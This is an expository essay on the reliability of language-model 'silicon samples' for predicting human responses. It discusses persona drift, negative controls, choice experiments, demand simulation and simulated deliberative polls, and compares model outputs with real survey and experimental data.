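If the model is guessing the customer's traits, stating them in the prompt should help. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but didn't fully correct it. They then described simulated cola buyers in detail and fixed the price of a rival brand at $8.26, the cola's regular price, so that the model could no longer infer the rival's price from the cola's. Every simulated customer then bought the cola at or below $8.26, and none bought it above that price. The prompt included the rival's price, which real shoppers often don't know.

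Psychologists use the term focalism for giving too much weight to whatever a description mentions. Adjusting for a rival's price in a simulation can introduce this bias, because the adjustment is part of the prompt and can change how the simulated person decides. Statisticians who analyse human data avoid this problem because they can adjust for the price after people have made their choices.

Gui and Toubia tested how much detail is too much using the panel of real people behind Twin-2K-500, who had taken the same pricing survey. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, the model's estimates of how many people would buy were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. The error then mostly grew as they added more traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, reaching 19.3 points with all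 30. They suggest focalism as an explanation, but didn't measure it separately from other effects of a longer prompt.

A researcher could add to both of Ines's prompts that her husband doesn't object to her working. That would keep the model from inferring a more permissive husband from the altered town. It would also draw attention to husbands' objections, which may have had nothing to do with her answer.

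### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experimental design in the prompt. They revised the prompt to state that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the experiment. Because the price is random, it is no longer evidence about the shop. The revised prompt reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

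They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In one version, they added Amazon purchase records, which contain no cases of people deciding not to buy. The table gives the average error in the share of people who would buy.

| Model | Blind test prompt | Design revealed in test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.2 points | 39.7 points |
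| Fine-tuned on the survey, blind | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey, design revealed | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey and Amazon records, blind | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey and Amazon records, design revealed | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Revealing the design in the test prompt reduced the error in every row. Among the fine-tuned models, it helped most when the training data mixed an experiment with ordinary purchases. Even with the design revealed, the original model did worse than always guessing that 50% of people would buy, which can never be off by more than 50 points. Most of the improvement came from training on real people's answers.

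The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may have come from dropping the customer role, and Gui and Toubia's results can't separate that effect from the effect of unblinding the prompt.

Mentioning an experiment can also lead a model to produce the result it has read about. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of real participants went along with the group. gpt-oss-120B never did when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but it did 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Two Llama models' answers hardly changed between the prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise warns that Gui and Toubia's remedy,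 an explicit experimental framing, may alter the psychological process a researcher wants to simulate. It is safer to describe the random assignment without naming the experiment or stating its hypothesis, because saying that a price is random reveals less than naming a famous study.

A prompt about Ines could specify that a national lottery chose her town for the workshop, which would give the model less reason to infer that the women there were unusually keen to work.

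### Checking traits that the intervention can't change

A researcher without human results can still check for drift. Lin and colleagues use negative controls, questions that would reveal a change in the person but whose answers the intervention can't affect. For example, opening a workshop next month can't change where Ines was born or how long she stayed at school. If simulated women report different birthplaces in the two towns, the researcher is comparing different women.

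To measure the difference, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance. If Z is the answer to a negative control question, the distance is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. In the example of the job offer, ambition is a trait that the offer doesn't change. The simulated shares are 80% ambitious and 20% not with an offer, and 40% and 60% without one, so the distance is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

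Small distances can arise by chance. If yes and no are equally likely and a researcher collects 30 answers in each condition, the distance will average about 0.10 even without drift. With five answers in each condition, it will average about 0.25. Lin and colleagues used 30 trials per simulated person for most models but only five for Gemini 3 Flash, so its results are harder to interpret.

The experiments covered six models. In a simulated survey, the model was given a statement that called border security either a top concern or a lower priority than reform, and was then asked how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. The negative controls included race, citizenship, party and ideology. In two other tests, the simulated person discussed a book or a film with an AI assistant that either praised or criticized it.

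The simulated people's traits differed between conditions in most of these tests. Lin and colleagues expect this drift to be larger in stronger models, because they are better at inferring a person from clues. The two smallest and oldest models did drift very little in the film test, but the smallest model drifted most in the survey, so the evidence on model strength is mixed.

A negative control must be something the intervention can't change, and some of the paper's controls are doubtful. One was a question about how much priority the government should give to dealing with terrorism. A real person who had just read about threats to national security might well answer that differently and still be the same person. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but a simulated person's ambition could change a great deal while her race stayed the same.

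### Holding the traits fixed

Lin and colleagues' method for reducing drift lets the model reveal which traits it has been guessing:

1. Simulate each person in both conditions and measure the distance on the negative controls.
2. If it is too large, ask the simulated person about further traits, such as religion or experience of living abroad, in both conditions.
3. Pool the answers from both conditions, choose one set at random for each person, and add it to her prompt in both conditions.
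4. Start the simulation again with the longer prompts, and repeat until the distance is small enough.

In the survey, the distance fell during this procedure, although general facts such as region, income, education and marital status increased it at first in several models. It fell once the prompts included religion and answers to questions closely related to immigration. In the book and film tests, the distance fell clearly for many models but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects shifted during the early rounds and then settled. A stable estimate may still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues didn't compare theirs with the effects on real people.

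In the job offer example, the procedure gives both conditions the same share of ambitious women, but that share is too high. Drawing equally from both conditions sets it at 60%, halfway between 40% and 80%. Then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of simulated women want paid work in either condition, so the estimated effect is correctly zero, although the real level is 50%. If an offer instead raised the share of ambitious women who want paid work by 10 points and left the others unchanged, the real average effect would be 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, but the adjusted simulation would give 0.6 × 10 = 6. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated population as a whole can change over the rounds.

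Traits that a model supplies can also bias the results. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues created about a million personas and varied how much of each description a language model wrote. The more the model wrote, the further the simulated votes and opinions moved from real ones, usually to the left. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the Democratic candidate won every state.

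Even when a prompt describes a trait correctly, the model may not keep that trait fixed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated person's appetite for risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They often did. This drift almost disappeared when the prompt gave the person a strong preference, such as for muted colours, but remained when it said the person had no preference. Across 477 test scenarios on colour and sound, the five models' answers shifted noticeably in 0% to 3.6% of cases when the prompt stated a definite preference, and in 37.7% to 76.3% when it stated that there was none. The models could usually report correctly that the person had no preference, so asking them to repeat the description wouldn't have exposed the problem.

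Ren and colleagues then blocked the models from using the description of risk appetite while comparing the options. This cut the drift by 72% to 88%, but it also removed nearly all of the effect that risk appetite should have had on decisions about risk. The drift and the intended effect seem to depend on the same internal pathway. Stating in the prompt that Ines has no strong feelings about tradition might therefore fail to stop the model from making her more modern in the altered town. Giving her firm views might stop it, but the prompt would then describe a different person.

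Some traits shouldn't be held fixed, because the intervention may change them. For example, Lin and colleagues added whether the person believes that US borders are secure. A statement about border security might change a real person's belief about this, and holding the belief fixed would then remove part of the statement's effect. Similarly, a new workshop might persuade Ines that a job is possible for someone like her. A researcher who fixed that belief in both prompts would remove one of the main ways the workshop could change her answer.

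In the upbringing version of the option-set test, even Ines's ambition has to vary, because growing up among women with jobs might have made her ambitious, and that would be part of the effect. Only what preceded her upbringing should stay the same, such as her parents' characters and their income when she was born. But a model's simulation of an ambitious woman from such a town combines women whom the town made ambitious with daughters of ambitious parents who moved there for work. Fixing her ambition would therefore remove part of the town's effect, while letting it vary would include differences that came from the parents.

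### When the model is wrong about how people respond

Except for fine-tuning on human answers, these remedies aim to keep the mix of people, P(X | A = a, L), the same in both conditions. They are not designed to correct the other part of the formula, E[Y | A = a, X, L], which is the average response of people of a given type in a given condition.

Suppose the workshop does change minds, and raises the share of less ambitious women who want paid work from 30% to 60%, while ambitious women stay at 80%. Demand in the altered town is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 68%, a rise of 18 points. A model that simulates the right women in both towns but leaves their wishes unchanged will estimate a rise of zero. The drifting model from the earlier example also left wishes unchanged, but its drift produced an estimate of 20 points, which is almost right by accident. Removing the drift would bring that estimate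 down to zero and make it much less accurate. A researcher would see the distance on the negative controls fall to zero and the estimate settle, with no sign that the estimate had become worse.

The problem would remain even if a model had learned everything about people in their actual conditions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory, which separates seeing what happens, doing something to change it, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Without causal assumptions, complete knowledge of what happens doesn't determine the effects of a change. For example, two theories of Ines's town could fit every survey ever taken there but predict different effects of the workshop.

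Correct causal assumptions also aren't sufficient if the model is wrong about the population. Plečko and colleagues tested models on ten sets of American statistics, covering subjects such as diabetes, income and drug use, and found that they generally did poorly. Such a model's estimates aren't guaranteed to be right, but a particular estimate can be. For example, if a model overstates the demand for work by 15 points in both towns, its estimate of the difference between them is still correct.

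Gui and Toubia could tell that their model was wrong because they had asked people about the same products at the same prices. Even without those answers, the inverted U would have looked suspicious, since economists expect demand to fall as prices rise. They have no comparable rule for how many women in Ines's town should want a job after a workshop opens. A simulated rise of 20 points would look just as plausible as one of 5, whether it came from the workshop or from a change in which women the model was simulating.

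## Predicting choices when prices and options change

In a choice experiment, researchers can describe hypothetical jobs and ask real women to choose between them. Women in a hypothetical town can't be surveyed, so this is the closest thing to an option-set test for which human answers are available. Researchers can give synthetic respondents the same choices and compare their answers with the women's.

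### How a choice experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, each participant chooses between options whose attributes vary at random. Ines might choose between a year-round job an hour away by bus and a four-month job within walking distance. The next pair would combine distance, season and pay differently. Because the combinations are random, nearby jobs pay no better on average than distant ones. If women choose 62% of the nearby jobs they see and 38% of the distant ones, being nearby raises a job's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points. Political scientists call this an average marginal component effect. Vignette experiments also vary the attributes at random, but participants usually rate one description at a time.

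Economists use such results to predict demand for options that nobody has offered yet. Suppose each attribute adds to or subtracts from a job's score, u, and having no job scores zero. In a standard model, the share of women who want the job is

eᵘ / (1 + eᵘ).

If the packing plant scores −1.4, 20% of women want to work there, as in the earlier example. If walking distance adds 0.8 and year-round work adds 0.6, the workshop scores 0 and 50% want to work there. A model that gave both weights the right sign but doubled their size would score the workshop at 1.4 and predict that 80% want to work there.

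### Right about direction, wrong about size

Synthetic respondents often make this kind of error. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* compares synthetic respondents from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the human participants in six published political studies. The studies contained 13 experimental set-ups on subjects such as immigration, housing and women candidates. Each synthetic respondent was given a real participant's demographic details and the same options.

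The models usually met or came close to the paper's standard of 70% agreement on the direction of an attribute's effect. They were worse at estimating its size, and their typical error often exceeded the paper's limit of 5 percentage points, which is also the median effect in 15 widely cited conjoint experiments. Their estimates for subgroups were even less reliable, and no model met the standard for predicting individuals' choices. Switching models often changed the estimates by more than ordinary sampling error would. The training data may also have included material about these studies, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. However, the paper deliberately used affordable models, so stronger ones might do better.

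All five models passed one test in every set-up by choosing each attribute about as often as people did. But this test is easy to pass. If 62% of the jobs that women choose are nearby, choosing by coin toss would give about 50%. The gap between those percentages is a distance of 0.09 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, and the limit for passing is 0.3.

A study of family ideals had similar results. *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) gave models the vignettes that 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States had rated. Like the human participants, the models preferred families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes, and ranked these effects in the same order. But they put too much weight on harmony and respect, and their ratings varied less, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. They also did not reproduce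 a difference between men's and women's answers. A model with these faults might underestimate how many women in Ines's town would take a job that their families argued about.

Models can understate or overstate the size of an effect. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes a laptop study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for more storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. But *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 17 models, choosing products as shopping assistants without playing a particular person, often reacted to prices, ratings and nudges three to ten times as strongly as people did.

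Training a model on people's earlier choices may not help it predict choices of a different kind. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) notes that when Brand and colleagues fine-tuned a model, its estimates improved for new features of the same product but got worse for other products. A model trained on choices between farm jobs might therefore be no better at predicting demand for work in a clinic.

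### What a person's earlier choices reveal

A few of a person's choices can give a model more information than a demographic profile. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) used a British survey in which 561 people made choices about home heating. In one part, they chose six times between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, with different costs, subsidies, maintenance and emissions each time. Two other parts covered insulation and ownership. The models had to predict the sixth choice in each part.

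DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, predicted people's choices correctly 47% of the time when given only information about their homes. Adding age, income and education did not change its accuracy, and adding attitudes instead lowered it to 43%. Adding each person's first five choices raised it to 77%. A mixed logit, a statistical model of choice that allows for differences in taste, was right 60% of the time. The three other language models never did better than 51%.

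The 77% is less impressive if most people keep choosing the same technology, because a model could then succeed by repeating their usual choice. But giving the models people's earlier choices corrected much of another error. Without them, the models chose gas boilers and uninsulated homes too rarely, perhaps because their training favours socially approved answers. A model with the same tendency might exaggerate how many women would choose a job over staying at home.

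### Choosing between whole lives

The most encouraging results come from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), in which Americans read pairs of short life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. One example story, which appears in the paper but not the survey, follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and never marries. The researchers randomly varied the person's income, year of birth and age at death in 28 basic stories, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population.

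GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the human results were published, so it couldn't have memorised them. Its instructions described it only as an adult American. The percentages below are calculated from the study's correlations.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a given person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Makes the same choice when asked again | 74% (the person herself) | 92% | 94% |

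GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This sounds as though the model understands people better than they understand each other, but beating this mark requires no insight into the individual. Suppose 70% of people prefer life A. Someone who always guesses A is right 70% of the time. A randomly chosen person agrees with another only when both choose A or both choose B, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the majority's share is p, the guesser's advantage is

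p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive whenever there is a majority but not unanimity.

In the study, people chose the more popular life in each pair 71% of the time on average. Someone who knew only which life was more popular could therefore predict their choices with 71% accuracy. GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much of the disagreement between people was due to inconsistency. If a person answers at random a fraction ν of the time and otherwise follows a stable preference, the correlation between their answers on two occasions is (1 − ν)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so ν is about 30%. After removing this noise, they estimated that about 80% of people truly preferred the more popular life in an average pair. They also estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately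 and 92% when it reasoned first, and guessed in the rest. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

Predicting the majority's preference is still useful, especially when no survey has measured it. The study also tested whether the model could estimate the rate at which people would trade one good for another, which is harder. When the model answered immediately, its valuations across the 28 stories had a correlation of about 0.92 with people's. It valued a longer life, measured in income, 44% more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. When the model reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better but overvalued a longer life by 126%.

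Telling GPT-5.4 about the person barely improved its predictions. Giving it her age, sex, marital status and number of children raised the correlation between its immediate answers and her choices only from 0.326 to 0.330. Adding her views on money, work, risk and long life raised it to 0.356. When the model reasoned before answering, the same information lowered the correlation from 0.356 to 0.331. The details changed the model's choices, but did not reliably bring them closer to the person's own.

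This suggests that the model was predicting a typical American. The results in *Answering the persona, not the person* fit this reading. Synthetic answers in that study correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average for people like the respondent, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the respondent's own answers.

### Predicting a real change in what people buy

Survey respondents don't spend real money, so it matters whether simulations also predict what people do when they spend their own. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an online shopping experiment that added new features to the fast delivery options in some regions of the United States. The share of orders using same-day delivery fell by 0.6 percentage points.

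The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon, built synthetic customers from the details of more than 15,000 real ones. A language model then chose a delivery option for each customer and order. Its choices showed the effect in the right direction but almost six times too large. To correct this, the researchers weighted each simulated choice cᵢ by θᵢ so that the weighted total, Σ θᵢcᵢ, came close to the real shares in 10% of the regions. They then used the same method to predict the shares in the other 90%.

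| Method | Change in same-day share, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Real experiment, all regions | −60 ± 8 |
| Simulation without correction | −350 |
| Real results from 10% of regions | −57 ± 27 |
| Simulation corrected by weighting | −65 ± 10 |
| Simulation corrected by adjusting each choice | −39 ± 9 |

The estimate of −65 is close to the real effect of −60, but the human results from a tenth of the regions were already close, at −57. The simulation improved precision, reducing the margin of error from 27 to 10. The correction in the last row is precise but wrong, since its range excludes −60. A company that had run the experiment in only a tenth of the regions would have needed a further check to know which correction to trust.

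Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict individual customers' choices in a separate conjoint survey with five options. The model was right 42.8% of the time with no information about the customer, 42.4% with a basic profile and 52.4% with seven of the customer's earlier choices. As in the heating study, only past choices improved the predictions. A planner would probably learn more about Ines by asking her to choose between a few pairs of invented jobs than by getting a longer description of her.

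### Adding and removing options

Most of these experiments change the attributes of the options, but an option-set test may add a new one. In the standard model above, a new option draws people from all the others in proportion to their shares, so the ratio between any two existing options stays the same. People don't always follow this rule. Suppose women are divided between a nearby job with low pay and a distant job with better pay. An employer then offers a third job that is further away than the second and pays less. Hardly anyone wants the third job, but it makes the second look better by comparison, so more women choose the second. Psychologists call the third job a decoy and the result the attraction effect.

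The effect of decoy options can be small in everyday purchases. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports that decoys shifted preferences by roughly 1% in 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery shops, and that the size of the shift depended on each shopper's past experience.

Language models don't reproduce the attraction effect consistently. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they acted as recruiters and the researchers added an inferior candidate. But in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the human participants showed the effect, while their twins showed no detectable effect. In the same experiment, neither the people nor the twins favoured an option more when a new one made it the middle choice. When only two options were available, the twins predicted the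 person's choice correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing an option can also change the relative probabilities a model gives to the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a question about how important family is. When the answers include "not at all important", a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%, a ratio of 12 to 1. Removing "not at all important", which the model had hardly used, might change those figures to 75% and 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Removing an answer from a survey scale differs from removing an option from someone's life, but a planner could easily mistake a 9-point shift for the effect of a new workshop.

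### A changed menu and a changed life

Even passing all these tests would show only that a model can predict how people with their current tastes choose from new options. The tests don't show whether it can predict how those tastes would change, because adaptive preferences form over years of having few options and a choice experiment changes the options for perhaps an hour.

In the formula for job scores, opening a workshop changes which jobs are available and what they are like, while growing up among women with jobs may change the weights, including how much a woman values having any job at all. Suppose such an upbringing adds 1 to the score of every job. The share of women who would want to work at the packing plant would then rise from 20% to 40%, and the share who would want to work at the workshop would rise from 50% to 73%. A perfect choice experiment in Ines's actual town would correctly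 predict the 50% for the day the workshop opened, but it would provide no information about the 73%.

The life stories can have the same problem, even though they cover whole lives and not just jobs, because the person choosing between them has lived only her own life. If Ines has learned not to want a job, she may prefer the story of a woman who never had one, and a model that predicted her choice correctly would reproduce that adaptation. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models could help estimate the preferences of people who left written traces but can't be surveyed, such as earlier generations. Some of those people may have grown up with other options, but nobody could collect new choices from them to check the estimates.

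Even small changes to a menu can take time to have their full effect. In the delivery experiment, same-day orders fell by 37 basis points in the first week and by 60 over the whole period. A simulation corrected with the first week's data estimated a fall of 41, so it missed most of the later growth in the effect. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model change over time, and they couldn't tell whether customers were adapting or something else had changed. Beliefs about whether women should work may take much longer to settle than delivery habits, possibly decades.

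Researchers could measure part of that slower change if a government opened workshops in randomly chosen towns. Twenty years later, girls who were small when the workshops opened would be adults, and researchers could offer them and women from the other towns the same choices between jobs. A model that had predicted the difference between the two groups in advance would have passed a much harder test than any of those above. The test would not check predictions about Ines herself, because the women in it would be of her daughters' generation.

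## Predicting opinions after people are informed and deliberate

A choice experiment changes Ines's options but not what she knows. The closest human data for testing the effects of information come from deliberative polls, which survey a representative group before and after its members study and discuss an issue. James Fishkin, who developed the method in the 1980s, argues that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if it could consider the issues under good conditions. Researchers can give a silicon sample the same questions and briefings and see whether its answers change as people's do.

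### What a deliberative poll measures

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received briefings with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They filled in confidential questionnaires before and after the event, and nobody asked the groups to reach a consensus.

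Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that the average positions of Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. NORC, the research organisation that recruited the participants, reports in *America in One Room* that Democrats' positive feelings towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

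A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but didn't attend. If news during those weeks had changed everyone's opinions, it would have changed theirs too, so the estimated effect of the event is

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

The control group's policy opinions hardly changed, so the event itself probably caused most of the shift.

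That effect combines reading, talking and spending a weekend with people from the other party. Fishkin and colleagues say that earlier deliberative polls found little or no change among people who only received information, so an information test on Ines is narrower than a deliberative poll. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll is itself limited to options its organisers chose in advance. A group discussing whether to subsidise the bus to the plant might never consider a workshop.

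Political scientists have also estimated informed opinion without informing anyone. Since the 1990s they have used surveys that include a short quiz on political facts. They fit a regression that predicts each person's opinion from their quiz score and demographic details, then use it to predict what everyone would say with a perfect score. If K is knowledge, Lᵢ is the set of traits of person i and n is the number of people, the estimated share who would say yes is

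(1/n) Σ P(Y = 1 | K = full, Lᵢ).

Applying this method to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 suggested that a fully informed public would be more conservative on some issues and more progressive on others.

The method assumes that uninformed people, once informed, would think like informed people with the same demographics. Suppose the packing plant opened a crèche last spring, and 20 of 100 women like Ines have heard about it. Ten of those 20 want paid work, as do ten of the other 80. The regression predicts that 50% would want work if everyone knew about the crèche. But perhaps the women who heard about it were already looking for a job. Telling the others might then change nothing, and the share who want work would stay at 20%. A language model simulating an "informed" woman can produce the same error through user drift, by simulating a woman who was already keener to work.

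### Giving simulated participants the same briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, simulated the participants of America in One Room with five models. They gave each model 13 facts about a real participant, such as party, age and income, and asked it to answer a question with a number from 0 to 10. A second prompt put a policy briefing before the same question and left out the model's first answer. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for all 526 participants. The other four models answered 20 of the questions, Gemini for all participants and the remaining three for 100 each.

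Five of the questions measured hostility towards "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. The table gives the average change on these five questions. A positive number is meant to indicate more hostility.

| | People simulated | Change in hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
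| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile, while real people became less hostile. Three other models' simulated participants became less hostile too, but their answers changed five to seven times as much as real people's. DeepSeek's answers barely changed.

GPT-5.1 did better on policy. Its average answer moved in the opposite direction from people's on 12 of the 47 proposals, whereas random guesses would be wrong on about half. But only 8% of its individual policy answers changed by two points or more, compared with 48% of people's, though some of the human changes are ordinary inconsistency.

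Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models conform to a stereotype of the person they are simulating instead of reasoning from the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy, after sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When they replaced the policy briefings with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility among GPT-5.1's simulated respondents fell by 0.75 instead of rising by 0.50, so political content seems to have triggered the hostility. They also asked simulated Democrats and Republicans about a named party. GPT-5.1's partisans became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and less critical of their own (−1.09), which fits a stereotype of partisans.

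### How well the stereotype explanation holds up

Five statements are very few, and one of them makes the averages misleading. The table shows how agreement with each statement changed.

| Statement about "those people" | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
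| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side's are better | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

Agreeing that the other side has good reasons indicates less hostility, but the published averages are calculated as if it indicated more. Reversing that statement's score changes the human average from −0.21 to −0.62, Gemini's from −1.36 to −1.31, and GPT-5.1's from +0.50 to +0.53. Gemini's average is then about twice the human average instead of six and a half times, and GPT-5.1's still has the wrong sign.

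GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75 when given the articles on pasta and chess, which shouldn't make anyone less hostile to the other party. Adding any text before the question apparently changes the answer, so the difference between the two prompts isn't only the effect of the briefing. Subtracting the −0.75, as one would subtract a control group's change, leaves −0.61 for Gemini, less than half its original shift. For GPT-5.1 it leaves +1.25, a larger error than before the adjustment.

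The models may also have misinterpreted the phrase "those people." Its meaning was clear from context in the survey, but each prompt contained only one question. Gemini's shift was −0.34 when the prompt named the opposing party, compared with −1.49 for simulated Democrats and −1.59 for simulated Republicans with the original wording. Much of Gemini's apparent overreaction therefore depends on how the question identifies the other party.

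Some results also fit poorly with a stereotype of partisans. GPT-5.1's simulated hostility rose most among independents (+0.69), to whom such a stereotype should apply least. Removing the party label from Gemini's prompts eliminated only about a third of its overshoot. Gemini's score on the questions about people's own party rose by 0.42, which Wali and Tayyab say conforms to a stereotype of people favouring their own party. But four of the five statements are criticisms, so a higher score ordinarily means thinking worse of one's party. The real participants answered only the version about "those people", so there is no human score to compare with this one.

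Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the human and simulated participants also went through different processes. The people in Dallas met members of the other party and talked with them for days, which can reduce hostility on its own, while the models mainly read briefings. If reading alone changes people little, DeepSeek's result could be close to right for people who only read. GPT-5.1's rise could even be right if information makes partisans hold their views more strongly, as Fishkin and colleagues expect. But Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and 10,100 people that found almost no such effect. When Wali and Tayyab also gave the models other simulated participants' views, GPT-5.1's rise shrank to 0.17, while Gemini's overshoot grew to 18 times the human change as originally scored.

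They also didn't use the human control group, so the human change of −0.21 is a before-and-after difference, not an estimate of the event's effect. The control group would show how much people's answers to these five statements change without deliberation. It would be just as useful to correlate human and simulated changes across the 47 policy proposals, as researchers did with GPT-4's predictions for the American survey experiments.

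### Simulated debates among Korean citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, checked whether simulated people have the right opinions before a debate and whether they then respond to one another. They used six models, mainly GPT-6-sol, and 640 Korean personas with short life stories. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight environmental and family policies from national surveys.

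GPT-6-sol's personas missed the real percentages for demographic groups by 29 points on average. For example, all of the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, the personas correctly showed which group was more in favour 49 times and showed the opposite 51 times, with ten ties. They did no better in the 39 comparisons where the real difference exceeded five points, getting 14 right and reversing 19. Adding life stories to the demographic facts didn't help, as the average error per question was 31 points with life stories and 30 without them.

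The researchers then put six personas in each simulated room, three on each side of an issue. In each of three rounds, every persona read the discussion so far and spoke once. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides, and most of the evenly divided rooms ended with a clear majority. Two other models judged the debates to be fairly respectful and increasingly responsive to what others had said.

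Much of this change also occurred in a control condition that Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, where each persona sees only its own earlier statements. On environmental priorities, an average of 5.7 of the six personas ended up on the same side after both debates and monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was less than half a persona per room. Hearing others mattered more on the one question where the personas had been divided from the start.

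People can also change their minds by thinking alone, and nobody put real people through the same monologues, so this result doesn't prove that the simulated change is unrealistic. But it does mean that a lively transcript isn't evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind. Random inconsistency can't explain the new majorities, because asking the question again without any speaking changed 16% of answers but left the rooms almost evenly divided. The personas seem to move towards the model's usual answer as they produce more text. GPT-6-sol's personas almost never changed sides when they were given a one-line reminder of their starting position.

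### Comparison with a real Korean panel

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues created 498 simulated citizens using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people in the first survey. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side.

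| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, even though each model correctly stated the panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked directly. Sealed monologues again produced results close to those of the debates, with final percentages between 27.9% and 48.6%.

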